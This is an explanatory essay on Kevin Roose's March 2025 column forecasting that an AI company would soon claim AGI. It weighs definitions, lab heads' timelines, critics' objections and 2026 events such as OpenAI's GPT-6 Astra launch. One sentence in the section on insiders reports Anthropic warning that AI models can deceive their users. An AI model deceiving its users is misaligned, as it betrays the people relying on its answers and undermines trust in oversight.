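# Kevin Roose's March 2025 column "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready."

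## What Roose forecast and why

"Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." is a column by the technology journalist Kevin Roose, published in *The New York Times* on 14 March 2025. Roose forecast that an AI company would soon claim to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks. He also warned that journalists, institutions and the wider public underestimated what was coming.

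Roose had been a columnist at the *Times* since 2017 and hosted its technology podcast, *Hard Fork*, with the journalist Casey Newton. *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* (Roush, 2026) reported on 18 June 2026 that Roose would leave the paper in August to start a media venture about AI with Newton. Roose's website now lists him as a contributing writer at *The Atlantic* and co-host, with Newton, of *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly podcast made with NPR. He has also written *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), a book on the race to build AGI.

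This account of the column relies on writers who quoted or summarised it, not on the column itself. The most useful is the technology critic Max Read, who responded to Roose in his newsletter, *Read Max*, on the day the column ran. CJR's *Q&A* (2025), a *Columbia Journalism Review* interview with Read, includes a short summary. One important sentence comes only from AGIRecord's *Kevin Roose*, an entry on an anonymous website that logs dated predictions about AGI.

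### Two definitions of AGI

In a passage Read quotes, Roose wrote that people usually define AGI as something like a general-purpose system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks a human can do". This definition is the most common in journalism and policy. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long used a different one. Its charter, according to Time, defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

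Neither definition has an agreed test, and a system could meet one without meeting the other. The cognitive-task definition covers everything a mind does, paid or not, including learning an unfamiliar game or remembering what a colleague said last month, but it leaves out physical skill. OpenAI's definition leaves out abilities that nobody pays for and covers only "most" of the work that people do pay for. But it requires the system to outperform people, not just equal them, and a strict reader could count physical work such as nursing and plumbing as economically valuable. A system that wrote better software and contracts than any professional, but could not learn a new job over several weeks as a trainee does, might come close to meeting OpenAI's definition and still fail the cognitive-task one.

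When the column appeared, at least one company had a contractual reason to care what counted as AGI. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. Time reported in January 2025 that the agreement tied AGI to a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for early investors, and that OpenAI's board could declare AGI achieved at its "reasonable discretion."

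### Shorter timelines in early 2025

By the time Roose wrote his column, several people close to the technology had shortened their timelines, their estimates of when AGI would arrive. Ten days earlier, on 4 March 2025, his *Times* colleague Ezra Klein had published "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. According to CJR, Klein's sources in the labs and in government expected AGI within two to three years. Klein told sceptical listeners, in a passage that Read reproduced that week, "It's not web3. It's not vaporware." Buchanan supplied the cognitive-task definition of AGI and called it canonical.

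The heads of three leading AI companies had spoken in January, beginning with Sam Altman of OpenAI. In *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", a phrase that leaves the definition unstated. VentureBeat (2025) dated the post to 5 January and noted that Altman had given no timeline. He did give one in a Bloomberg interview quoted by Time, saying that AGI would "probably get developed" during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He added that AGI had become "a very sloppy term".

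Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, had until recently been unsure whether AI could surpass human abilities at all. He told an interviewer that month that his uncertainty was "greatly reduced", as The Decoder, an AI news site, reported, and he spoke of it happening in the next two or three years. He was more guarded at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Windows Central quotes him as saying that he didn't know "if it'll be 2027" when AI became better than almost all people at almost everything, and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". In February, after a summit on AI in Paris, Anthropic said that capabilities comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly no later than 2030. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges* attributed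 that statement, which did not use the term AGI, to Amodei.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was the most cautious of the three. In an interview published on 23 January, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he put AGI "probably three to five years away" and did not expect any laboratory to reach it in 2025. He also set the highest standard for AGI, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of a human being. Four days after Roose's column, *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that he gave a range of five to ten years, which overlaps the range from less than two months earlier only at five.

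Converted to calendar years, these statements agree less than they seemed to at the time. Hassabis's January range runs from 2028 to 2030 and his March range from 2030 to 2035. Altman's covers anything up to the start of 2029. Of the three, only Amodei named the years that Roose later would, and he hedged. Researchers at large were further still from Roose's dates. In the largest survey then available, more than 2,700 researchers collectively estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2027, Time reported. They had answered in late 2023, though, before the advances that influenced the lab heads.

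### What the forecast was

Roose believed that one or more AI companies "will claim they've created an artificial general intelligence", "probably in 2026 or 2027, but possibly as soon as this year" (2025). The journalist Philip Elmer-DeWitt reproduced the forecast on its own in *Kevin Roose has seen the future of Artificial Intelligence*.

Roose forecast that a company would claim to have built AGI. An announcement would therefore fulfil the forecast whether or not it was true, and the company could pick whichever definition of AGI suited it. Altman's January post still would not have counted, because knowing how to build AGI is not the same as having built it. It is unclear from Roose's wording whether a chief executive's offhand remark on a podcast would count as a company's claim, or whether a company that says its system is AGI "by some definitions" has made one.

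Many readers took the column as a capability forecast, meaning a forecast that a system will actually have the abilities that define AGI. AGIRecord files it as a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2026, and CJR grouped Roose with journalists who were telling their colleagues to expect AGI. A sentence that only AGIRecord carries supports this reading. In it, Roose allows that AGI may come a decade later than he expects, "in 2036, rather than 2026". If the quotation is accurate, he expected AGI itself, and not just an announcement of it, in about 2026.

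Roose connected the two forecasts in another passage, which Read quoted in full. He predicted arguments over whether the announced system was "real" AGI, but thought that they "mostly won't matter" because, either way, "we are losing our monopoly on human-level intelligence". This version of the capability forecast has no threshold, so nobody could say on a given date whether people had lost that monopoly. Anyone can check whether a company has made an announcement, which makes the claim forecast the part of the column that events can most clearly confirm or refute, though it is also the least informative about the technology.

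Roose also judged, in his headline, that society was not ready. CJR quotes him as having come to believe that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand". This judgement does not depend on the dates he forecast. A company might falsely claim in 2026 to have built AGI, which would fulfil his forecast about claims but not his forecast about capability. A laboratory might build AGI and keep quiet about it, with the opposite result. Governments could be prepared or unprepared in either case.

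### Testimony from insiders

Read listed Roose's reasons for taking AI progress more seriously: predictions from insiders, increasingly powerful models, and the principle that "Overpreparing is better than underpreparing." Read called each reason supportable, though they did not convince him. His objection was to the term AGI.

One argument for listening to insiders is that companies train and test their models well before releasing them, so their staff see abilities that outsiders can only hear about. OpenAI had announced a model called o3 in December 2024 and still had not released the full version when Roose's column appeared. That same week, Altman published a short story by another unreleased model and did not know when the public would get it. Another argument is that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all gave timelines of years rather than decades, even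 though the companies hire from one another and each had reason to show that a rival was exaggerating. Buchanan, who had no AI product to sell, also took the prospect seriously. Some insiders also volunteered bad news, which companies rarely do in advertising. In its Paris statement, Anthropic warned that AI models can deceive their users and that the change could greatly disrupt labour markets.

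Critics strongly object that lab heads profit from high expectations and have made premature predictions before. Insiders' enthusiasm may be poor evidence that AGI is near, but it is rather good evidence that somebody will soon claim to have built it, because the people talking in January 2025 would also decide whether to make the announcement. A chief executive who already writes that the company knows how to build AGI may soon write that it has done so. An incentive to exaggerate makes such a claim more likely, even though it weakens the forecast about capability.

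### Progress in the models

By March 2025, considerable evidence supported Roose's point about more powerful models. The evidence below dates from that period and is not a list of the column's own examples.

The main novelty was a way of training models to reason. Developers give a language model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a math or coding problem. The model writes out a long series of steps and then an answer. If the answer is right, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make similar steps more likely. Developers repeat this over a very large number of problems. No human has to grade each step, and the correct solutions can be used to train the next model.

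Reasoning models soon produced better results. GPQA Diamond is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models) made up of science questions that most non-specialists get wrong even with a search engine. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, did only somewhat better than guessing. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, answered more than 70 per cent correctly in the autumn of 2024, about as many as people with doctorates in the relevant fields. In December OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which earlier models had scored around 2 per cent.

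Ordinary users could see some of the change. OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had begun to sell tools that search the web and write long reports. Klein had asked OpenAI's version, Deep Research, for a report on constitutional questions. In the interview, he said the report, which took minutes, was at least as good as the median work his own teams could produce in days. Read thought people were too easily impressed by the report format, but he accepted that AI output had become much more reliable since 2022 and that more people had found real uses for it.

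This supports AGI by 2026 or 2027 only if skill at problems a program can check carries over to work that no program can check, and nobody could know in March 2025 whether it would. Hassabis had doubts, and told Kantrowitz in their interview that current systems still lacked long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large goal into layers of smaller ones. He also said they were strong in some areas but "surprisingly weak" in others. His own benchmark was whether a system could have invented Go, rather than just play it at champion level, or discovered relativity with the information Einstein had. The test scores gave good reason to expect rapid improvement but much less reason to pick a year, since no test has an agreed score that counts as AGI.

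### Preparing early

Roose's remaining argument depends less on getting the date right. In the sentence from AGIRecord, he argues that even if AGI does not come until 2036, people should "start preparing for it now". The argument rests on a comparison of two mistakes, preparing too early and preparing too late.

Suppose that at the start of 2025 a government considers a programme to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and support workers who lose their jobs. The programme takes two years and $2 billion to build, then costs $0.5 billion a year to run. If AGI arrives before the programme is ready, the country suffers $10 billion of avoidable damage a year until it is. The government can start now or wait until AGI arrives.

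Say that AGI arrives at the start of 2036. A government that started in 2025 has had its programme ready since 2027 and has paid for nine idle years, at a cost of $4.5 billion. A government that waited saves this money but goes unprotected for two years while it builds, at a cost of $20 billion. Both pay the $2 billion for construction, so that sum drops out. Being nine years early costs less than a quarter as much as being two years late. In general, starting early is the cheaper mistake when

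idle years × yearly upkeep < years needed to build × yearly damage.

With these numbers, the idle period would have to last 40 years before waiting became the better choice. If AGI instead arrives at the start of 2026, the government that starts now is still unprepared for one year and loses $10 billion, while the government that waits loses $20 billion. Starting now is better in both cases, so the government doesn't need to know which date is right.

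The result depends heavily on the example's assumptions, including that AGI will come at some point. If AGI may never come, the government risks spending $12 billion for nothing before closing the programme after 20 years of upkeep. Weighed against the $15.5 billion saved if AGI comes in 2036, that loss means starting now is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI is above about 44 per cent. If the yearly damage were $50 billion, the threshold would fall to about 11 per cent. Someone who thinks AGI very unlikely, or its harms modest, can therefore accept every step of the argument and still decline to prepare. An advocate could answer that part of the programme would be useful against existing AI systems, so less of the money would be wasted if AGI never came.

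The example also assumes that AGI comes without usable warning. If the government could reliably see it coming two years ahead, it could begin building in 2034, be ready in time, and save nine idle years of upkeep. Preparing early is worthwhile when the warning is shorter than the time needed to build. Laws, trained staff and benefit systems take years to put in place, and if insiders learn of advances long before governments do, governments may have little warning.

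The assumption that the government knows what to build is harder to defend. If the programme of 2025 aimed at the wrong problems and prevented only a fifth of the damage, it would save $4 billion in 2036 after costing $4.5 billion in upkeep, and starting early would have been a mistake even though AGI arrived. Early rules might also do harm, for instance by holding back useful products, and that harm is not included in the example. Klein also thought the country unprepared. One reason he gave, ten days before Roose's column and in the introduction that Read quotes, was that "it's not clear what it would mean to prepare".

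## The critics' case and the replies to it

Most of Roose's critics in 2025 were responding to something other than this column. Max Read discussed it in an interview that CJR published on 9 April, but his newsletter quoted below came out before the column and responded to Ezra Klein's interview and a social media post by Roose. Dave Karpf was also responding to Klein. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, cited the column in a footnote to a longer attack on talk of AGI. Gary Marcus and the website Defector criticised other things Roose had written, and Henry Farrell objects to a whole way of thinking about AI. Some of these critics' arguments are against the capability forecast itself, while others are only against what people do with it.

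### A term without a test

Read told CJR he didn't think that AGI "means anything", because no widely accepted definition includes anything measurable. He also objected that the term makes people imagine a threshold, like Dr Frankenstein throwing a switch, whereas AI systems improve and spread gradually, changing business and politics as they go. About a week before the column, Read had written that talk of AGI leaves everyone waiting for "a kind of eschatological product announcement", a last day that people can only prepare for and after which they have lost control.

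The history of the term supports him. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) traces it from the physicist Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 meant systems usable in almost any military or industrial operation that would otherwise need a human mind. A few years later, the researchers who popularised the term defined it as matching what a "competent human" can do. Others now require a system to match any expert at every task. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists four incompatible standards now in use, and the same model can do well by one and badly by another. The standards are economic value at OpenAI, efficiency of learning for the researcher François Chollet, a profile of cognitive skills at Google DeepMind, and the acceleration of science at Anthropic.

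A vague term can still refer to something real. Historians have no agreed test for when a country became industrial, but someone who forecast in 1780 that Britain would soon become industrial would have been right about something important. The forecast would have been hard to defend only if it had named a year. Read's objection similarly makes "2026 or 2027" close to meaningless as a date for AGI itself. It does not affect Roose's forecast that companies will claim to have built AGI, and the looser warning that machines will match people at more and more mental work needs only a rough definition. Read did not object to that warning. He said journalists could drop the term without denying that AI was powerful.

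### Who gains from the forecast

Read's remaining complaint to CJR was that a journalist who announces that AGI is coming helps AI companies raise money. He thought Altman had a special reason to be grateful because of the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Later reporting made the link between AGI claims and money look even closer. According to Goldman, by August 2025 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and was reportedly pushing to remove the clause. OpenAI staff had argued over whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress might make it harder to declare AGI.

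This part of the objection no longer applies, though the companies still need investors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 3 September 2026 that AGI no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement, and Huxiu explains that a fixed term has replaced the AGI trigger.

A remark by Max Tegmark, who is just as suspicious of the companies, suggests a reply to the rest of this criticism. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. When Altman began to play down the term AGI in the summer of 2025, Tegmark told Goldman that this was a way to avoid regulation while OpenAI went on building. If a company gains both by talking about AGI and by keeping quiet, no one can infer from its interests whether AGI is near. Those interests do give reporters a reason to look for other evidence, which Read wanted them to do anyway.

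The AI Now Institute had a broader worry, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal. On this reasoning, AGI will solve some hard problem, so anything that slows AGI down delays the solution, and any harm done in building it, even harm that makes the problem worse, counts as part of the solution. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres by saying that people were not organised to stop climate change and AI had a better chance. Unlike older promises of a technical fix, the promise of AGI does not have to include any account of how the fix would work. The institute also thought that this promise lets governments put off dealing with the AI systems they already have, and sidelines nurses, parents and workers who know the places where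 companies want to install those systems.

The institute also cited a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear of Japan. The programme was meant to produce general advances in AI, and it failed by its own standards. The institute also criticised people who warn of AI catastrophe, because their warnings too make the technology sound all-powerful. James O'Sullivan later made a similar case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) against technologists who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe.

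Roose's column is a poor example of the habit that Schmidt's remark shows clearly, because Roose used the forecast to urge institutions to do more, not to justify putting up with some present harm. AI Now's argument also gives a reason to take the forecast seriously. The institute expects AGI, if anyone ever builds it, to concentrate power further in the few companies that already control the data and the computing. Somebody who fears that outcome has more reason to act if it might be two years away than if it is a fantasy. AI Now describes a misuse of the forecast, and people can misuse a forecast just as easily whether it is true or false.

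### Can insiders be believed?

Roose and Klein both relied on people inside the industry. Before the column ran, Read had objected that such people had been whispering about imminent AGI for years, and that even the smartest of them had little credibility left on timelines. Dave Karpf agreed in *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*. He thought Klein's sources were sincere and granted that they had information he lacked, but he argued that insiders tend to be believers to begin with and then have professional and financial incentives to be optimistic.

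Two weeks after the column, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a report from the news agency AFP, quoted Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt. He said that companies had made big investments which "have to pay off", and that they promoted their technology by claiming it was so dangerous that only they could operate it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, gave a kinder explanation, that researchers who think current methods are very powerful are more likely to join the companies using them. On this account the insiders are sincere, but their agreement is still weak evidence that AGI is close, because if the companies mostly hire believers, their staff will agree whether or not it is.

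How much insiders' bias matters depends on how often they would predict AGI if it were *not* coming. Suppose a reader puts the chance of AGI within three years at 20 per cent, and thinks lab employees would predict it nine times in ten if it were coming and six times in ten if it weren't. Their prediction multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises the reader's estimate to about 27 per cent. An academic with no financial stake might predict it six times in ten if it were coming and only twice in ten if it weren't. That prediction would multiply the odds by three, raising the estimate from 20 to about 43 per cent. The figures are made up, but they show that bias weakens testimony without turning it into evidence for the opposite view.

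Defenders of the forecast could name such academics. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, both warned about powerful AI. But these two are not a random sample. Out of thousands of researchers, some eminent ones will be alarmed in any year, and reporters will find them, so their existence changes the estimate much less than the calculation above suggests. A survey comes closer to a random sample, and one published in March 2025 gave evidence against the forecast. According to the AI Now Institute, 76 per cent of the nearly five hundred researchers who answered the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said much the same to AFP, even though his company was spending heavily on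 AI.

That survey also has a gap, because it asked about scaling up existing methods and not about dates. A researcher could expect AGI in 2028 through some new idea and still be among the 76 per cent. The outside voices weaken the charge of bias, because they show that people the companies don't pay can reach the insiders' view, but they don't answer it. That would take evidence that doesn't depend on what the companies say about themselves, and there was little of it in March 2025.

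### A convenient miracle

Karpf was skeptical of AGI mainly because it would be so convenient. He saw the American government breaking down, alliances failing and the climate getting worse, and AGI was supposed to fix everything just in time. He thought this came from reasoning backwards. An investor assumes AGI will arrive within ten years, works out that it will need far more chips and energy, and then assumes breakthroughs in both. Karpf accepted this as a way to invest private money or write science fiction, but argued that as public policy it leads to things like dismantling the agency that runs air traffic control in the hope that AI will soon be good enough to replace it. He added that real research has no final hard problem, because each solution reveals more problems.

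Wishful thinking is a good explanation for some of what Karpf describes, but a poor one for Roose, who was warning people rather than consoling them and whose advice doesn't depend on AGI arriving on time. The main disagreement is over Karpf's conclusion that people should work on today's emergencies and leave transformative futures to their "future selves", since Roose wanted them to start preparing now.

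Ó hÉigeartaigh sided with Roose on this without vouching for the dates. He told Barfield that even if Altman and Amodei were too optimistic, people should take the possibility seriously because AGI "would be the biggest thing that would ever happen". He said that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, or of another giant pandemic by then, "we'd put some time into planning for it".

Like Roose's own case for preparing early, this argument doesn't depend on the insiders being right, so it avoids the charge of bias. But someone still has to estimate the probability. Planners can work out the odds of a pandemic from past pandemics. AGI has no such record, and if the only numbers came from interested parties, anyone could demand a public programme by naming a large enough disaster. The researchers' survey helps Ó hÉigeartaigh more than the sceptics, because nearly a quarter of the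 respondents did not call it unlikely that scaling alone would produce AGI. That is ample reason to plan for an event of that size. The survey doesn't show how much to spend or what to give up, and Karpf could fairly ask about both.

### Roose's record

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, objected to a different article. In it, Roose, who had never written a line of code, described using AI tools to build small apps, including one that suggested lunches from a photo of a fridge. According to Marcus's *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose*, the article had four faults. Roose hadn't checked whether the model was repeating code from its training data, which it may have been, since programs that turn fridge photos into recipes were already on the web. He had underestimated how hard the last 20 per cent of a task is after an easy first 80. He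 had ignored debugging and maintenance, which are harder than writing code and which a non-programmer can't do. And the *Times* had apparently not made him check any of it with an expert. Marcus expected errors to persist in automatically written code for decades, especially in novel systems.

This criticism of the article holds up well, because a lunch app that already exists is weak evidence that AI can program. But it was a much worse guide to what came next. By February 2026 programmers were saying they had given up writing code by hand. Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) centres on an essay by Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, who described models that write tens of thousands of lines, open the application, test it and keep fixing it until it works. Marcus called that essay "weaponized hype" and pointed out that Shumer gave no data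 on errors. Shumer also has a product to sell. Fowler's account in *November Inflection* (2026) is harder to dismiss. Fowler has programmed for almost four decades, wrote a last line of code by hand in late 2025, and has shipped plenty of AI-written software since. But Fowler is an expert who can tell when the code is wrong, and this experience doesn't show that Roose's non-programmers can.

Marcus has partly changed his position. His 2026 essay *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* applies that phrase to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He attributed its success to the conventional, rule-based code at its centre, which he took as support for his old argument that language models are not enough on their own. He may be right about the reason, but the disputed forecast was about what AI systems would be able to do, and a hybrid system that writes good software is evidence for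 it.

Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* criticizes a post in which Roose wrote that nobody can be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is". Apart from its insults, the article makes two accusations. The first is that Roose made careful critics look like cranks by merging a claim that almost nobody disputes, that AI has some uses, with much bigger ones, such as that it is truly intelligent and that everybody should adopt it. The second is that he had been enthusiastic about cryptocurrency and NFTs and learned nothing from their collapse.

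The first charge is fair to the post as worded, but the people Roose had in mind do exist. Read, who is skeptical of the AGI forecast, admitted that smug dismissals of the whole technology often annoyed him too. He also noticed that columns defending AI seldom named the people they were answering. A bad call on crypto is some reason to trust Roose's enthusiasm less, but it isn't evidence about AI models. In his CJR interview, Read asked for someone to explain why AI should succeed where crypto had not. He gave the start of an answer in his own newsletter, where he wrote that people with no stake in AI, himself included, had found ordinary uses for it.

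### A printing press or a rival mind

Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins, doubts that "intelligence" is the right category. In March 2025 he, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in the journal *Science* that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, like libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what many others know. A model condenses a large body of writing into statistical patterns, losing detail in the process, much as a market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, contrasted this view with visions of AGI and the singularity. Read also preferred it, and thought that if AI did prove to be the biggest story of the age, it would be as the next printing press.

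The obvious reply to comparing A.I. with a printing press is that A.I., unlike a press, can prove theorems. Farrell (2026) addressed this in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*. He and Shalizi suggest that the model holds something like floor plans of all written knowledge and can connect rooms that lie far apart. An ordinary computer program, called a harness, connects the model to other software. The model proposes a combination of mathematical ideas, and the harness passes it to Lean, a language for checking proofs, then returns the result to the model, which tries again. Repeated very fast and at great expense, this process produces proofs or, with a different target, break-ins to computer systems.

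That describes well how these systems work, and it weakens a cruder claim that the AI Now Institute drew partly from Farrell in 2025, that AI cannot create and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. If remixing can settle questions that defeated mathematicians for decades, being limited to remixing doesn't rule out much. Farrell's view still holds, but only because it no longer predicts that AI will stop short of some ability, so it no longer counts against a forecast of abilities. It still matters for deciding what to prepare for, because someone who thinks of AI as a new kind of bureaucracy will ask who controls it and what it leaves out, without waiting for it to become conscious.

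### From GPT-5 to November 2026

For some months after the column, events favoured the sceptics. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. Goldman described modest improvements and a system that routed each question to a suitable model. Ben Goertzel, who had helped popularise the term AGI, said GPT-5 was nowhere near AGI because it lacked real understanding and could not keep learning. Altman now called AGI "not a super-useful term". Schmidt, who in April had predicted AGI within three to five years, urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. But one disappointing product is weak evidence about a trend. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that companies, whatever terms they used, were still trying to build systems smarter than any human.

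Fifteen months later, the historian Rutger Bregman moved away from the critics. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he wrote on 11 November that he had agreed for years with critics who called AI a con, and had then gone back to check their predictions. He cited the engineer Dan Luu, who went through 26 forecasts by the critic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong. Bregman contrasted Zitron with Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 had no job in the industry and "nothing to sell". Kokotajlo correctly predicted that year that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks by themselves, and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots.

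This kind of record is a better reply to Karpf than Hinton's or Bengio's standing, because Kokotajlo made his predictions before he worked at OpenAI and had a motive. But Bregman chose an easy opponent in Zitron, and his tally leaves out bad forecasts from Kokotajlo's side, such as Altman's suggestion in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025. Most of the critics in this dispute had made no dated predictions to score. Bregman also praised only forecasts of what AI can do, and acknowledged that daily life still felt fairly normal.

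Two days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) announced a similar change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He now expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He agreed with the philosopher Toby Ord that AI has shown very little ability to ask deep new questions, but argued that AI research hardly needs that ability. Laboratories want training methods that measurably work, and a tireless system can find those by combining known ideas and testing them.

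Bregman and Patel both relied on the same report by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, so their conversions are not independent evidence, and the report matters more than either of them. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Unlike earlier evidence about the inside of a laboratory, this did not rest on a chief executive's word. The report covers one company and does not address when AGI will arrive, but it answers the charge of bias far better than anything Roose's defenders had in 2025.

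Patel had not concluded that AGI was already here. For a year and a half he had argued that models lack basic abilities to learn, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, on 24 November, he still thought it "totally wrong" to suppose that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) argued that a forecaster can be right about the direction of AI and wrong about its speed or scale, a distinction that also suits Roose's column. Williams also refused to dismiss the believers as charlatans, since they include pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected the revised timelines that followed the METR report, but he also included a section on the many remaining sceptics.

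Marcus is one of the critics, though his case has shifted. On 3 September, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI's new model appeared to be a genuine advance but was not proof of AGI. He added, "I doubt the world is ready," which is very close to Roose's headline. By 13 November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) was basing his argument on unreliable output and on profits too small for the trillions invested. A technology could have both problems and still meet Roose's forecast.

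The disagreement among specialists is narrower than it was in 2025. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil on 27 November. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that either probability was high enough to require a plan.

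## Whether an AI company has claimed AGI, and whether the claim is true

By early December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and its president had both said publicly, with hedges, that AGI was here or practically here. Whether this fulfills Roose's forecast that an AI company would claim AGI depends on how much the hedges matter. Judging whether the two men were right requires a much larger body of evidence, most of it from September 2026 or later.

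### From "whooshing by" to "the AGI era"

Altman spoke first, telling the *Big Technology Podcast* late in 2025 that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, and adding, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him offering this as something people might agree on so that they could move on to superintelligence. He admitted that "we never defined" AGI. He proposed defining superintelligence much more exactly, as a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person can, even one helped by AI.

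Sam Altman went further in Forbes' *The Alchemist of AI* (2026), a profile in the February/March issue. "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," he said, but according to Gizmodo he later said he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Forbes that he didn't think they were "anywhere close", and that it was "not about Sam or me declaring it". In New Delhi that February, Altman again said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026).

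The background to Nadella's remark about declaring AGI was the AGI clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, from October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI never used this official procedure in the roughly six months before the clause appears to have ended, with a new agreement on 27 April 2026.

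The clearest claim came from Brockman on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. He ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, quoted him as saying "I think we're there." He was vaguer about when AGI had arrived. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he had once expected AGI to come all at once but now thought it had come in bits and pieces, so anyone who wanted to call Astra the first AGI could reasonably do so.

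OpenAI did not repeat this on its launch page. *GPT-6 Astra* introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but two days after the release the page mentioned AGI only in the name of a benchmark, ARC-AGI. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on another podcast shortly before the launch. He saw no significance in declaring AGI, although he thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least".

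Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), this was the third time he had said so. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He did not mention that test in September, and nobody has shown that Astra could pass it. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and he plainly does.

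### Scoring the claim forecast

On a loose reading, a company claims AGI when its president tells a room of reporters that he thinks it has arrived. By that standard, the forecast came true on 3 September 2026, less than eighteen months after the column and within the period Roose thought most likely. But the loose reading also makes the forecast rather easy to fulfil, because it is hard to exclude Altman's podcast remark in 2025, when Roose saw only an outside chance of such a claim. Whether that remark counts is arguable, since Altman's "we" may have meant the whole industry and he was making a proposal.

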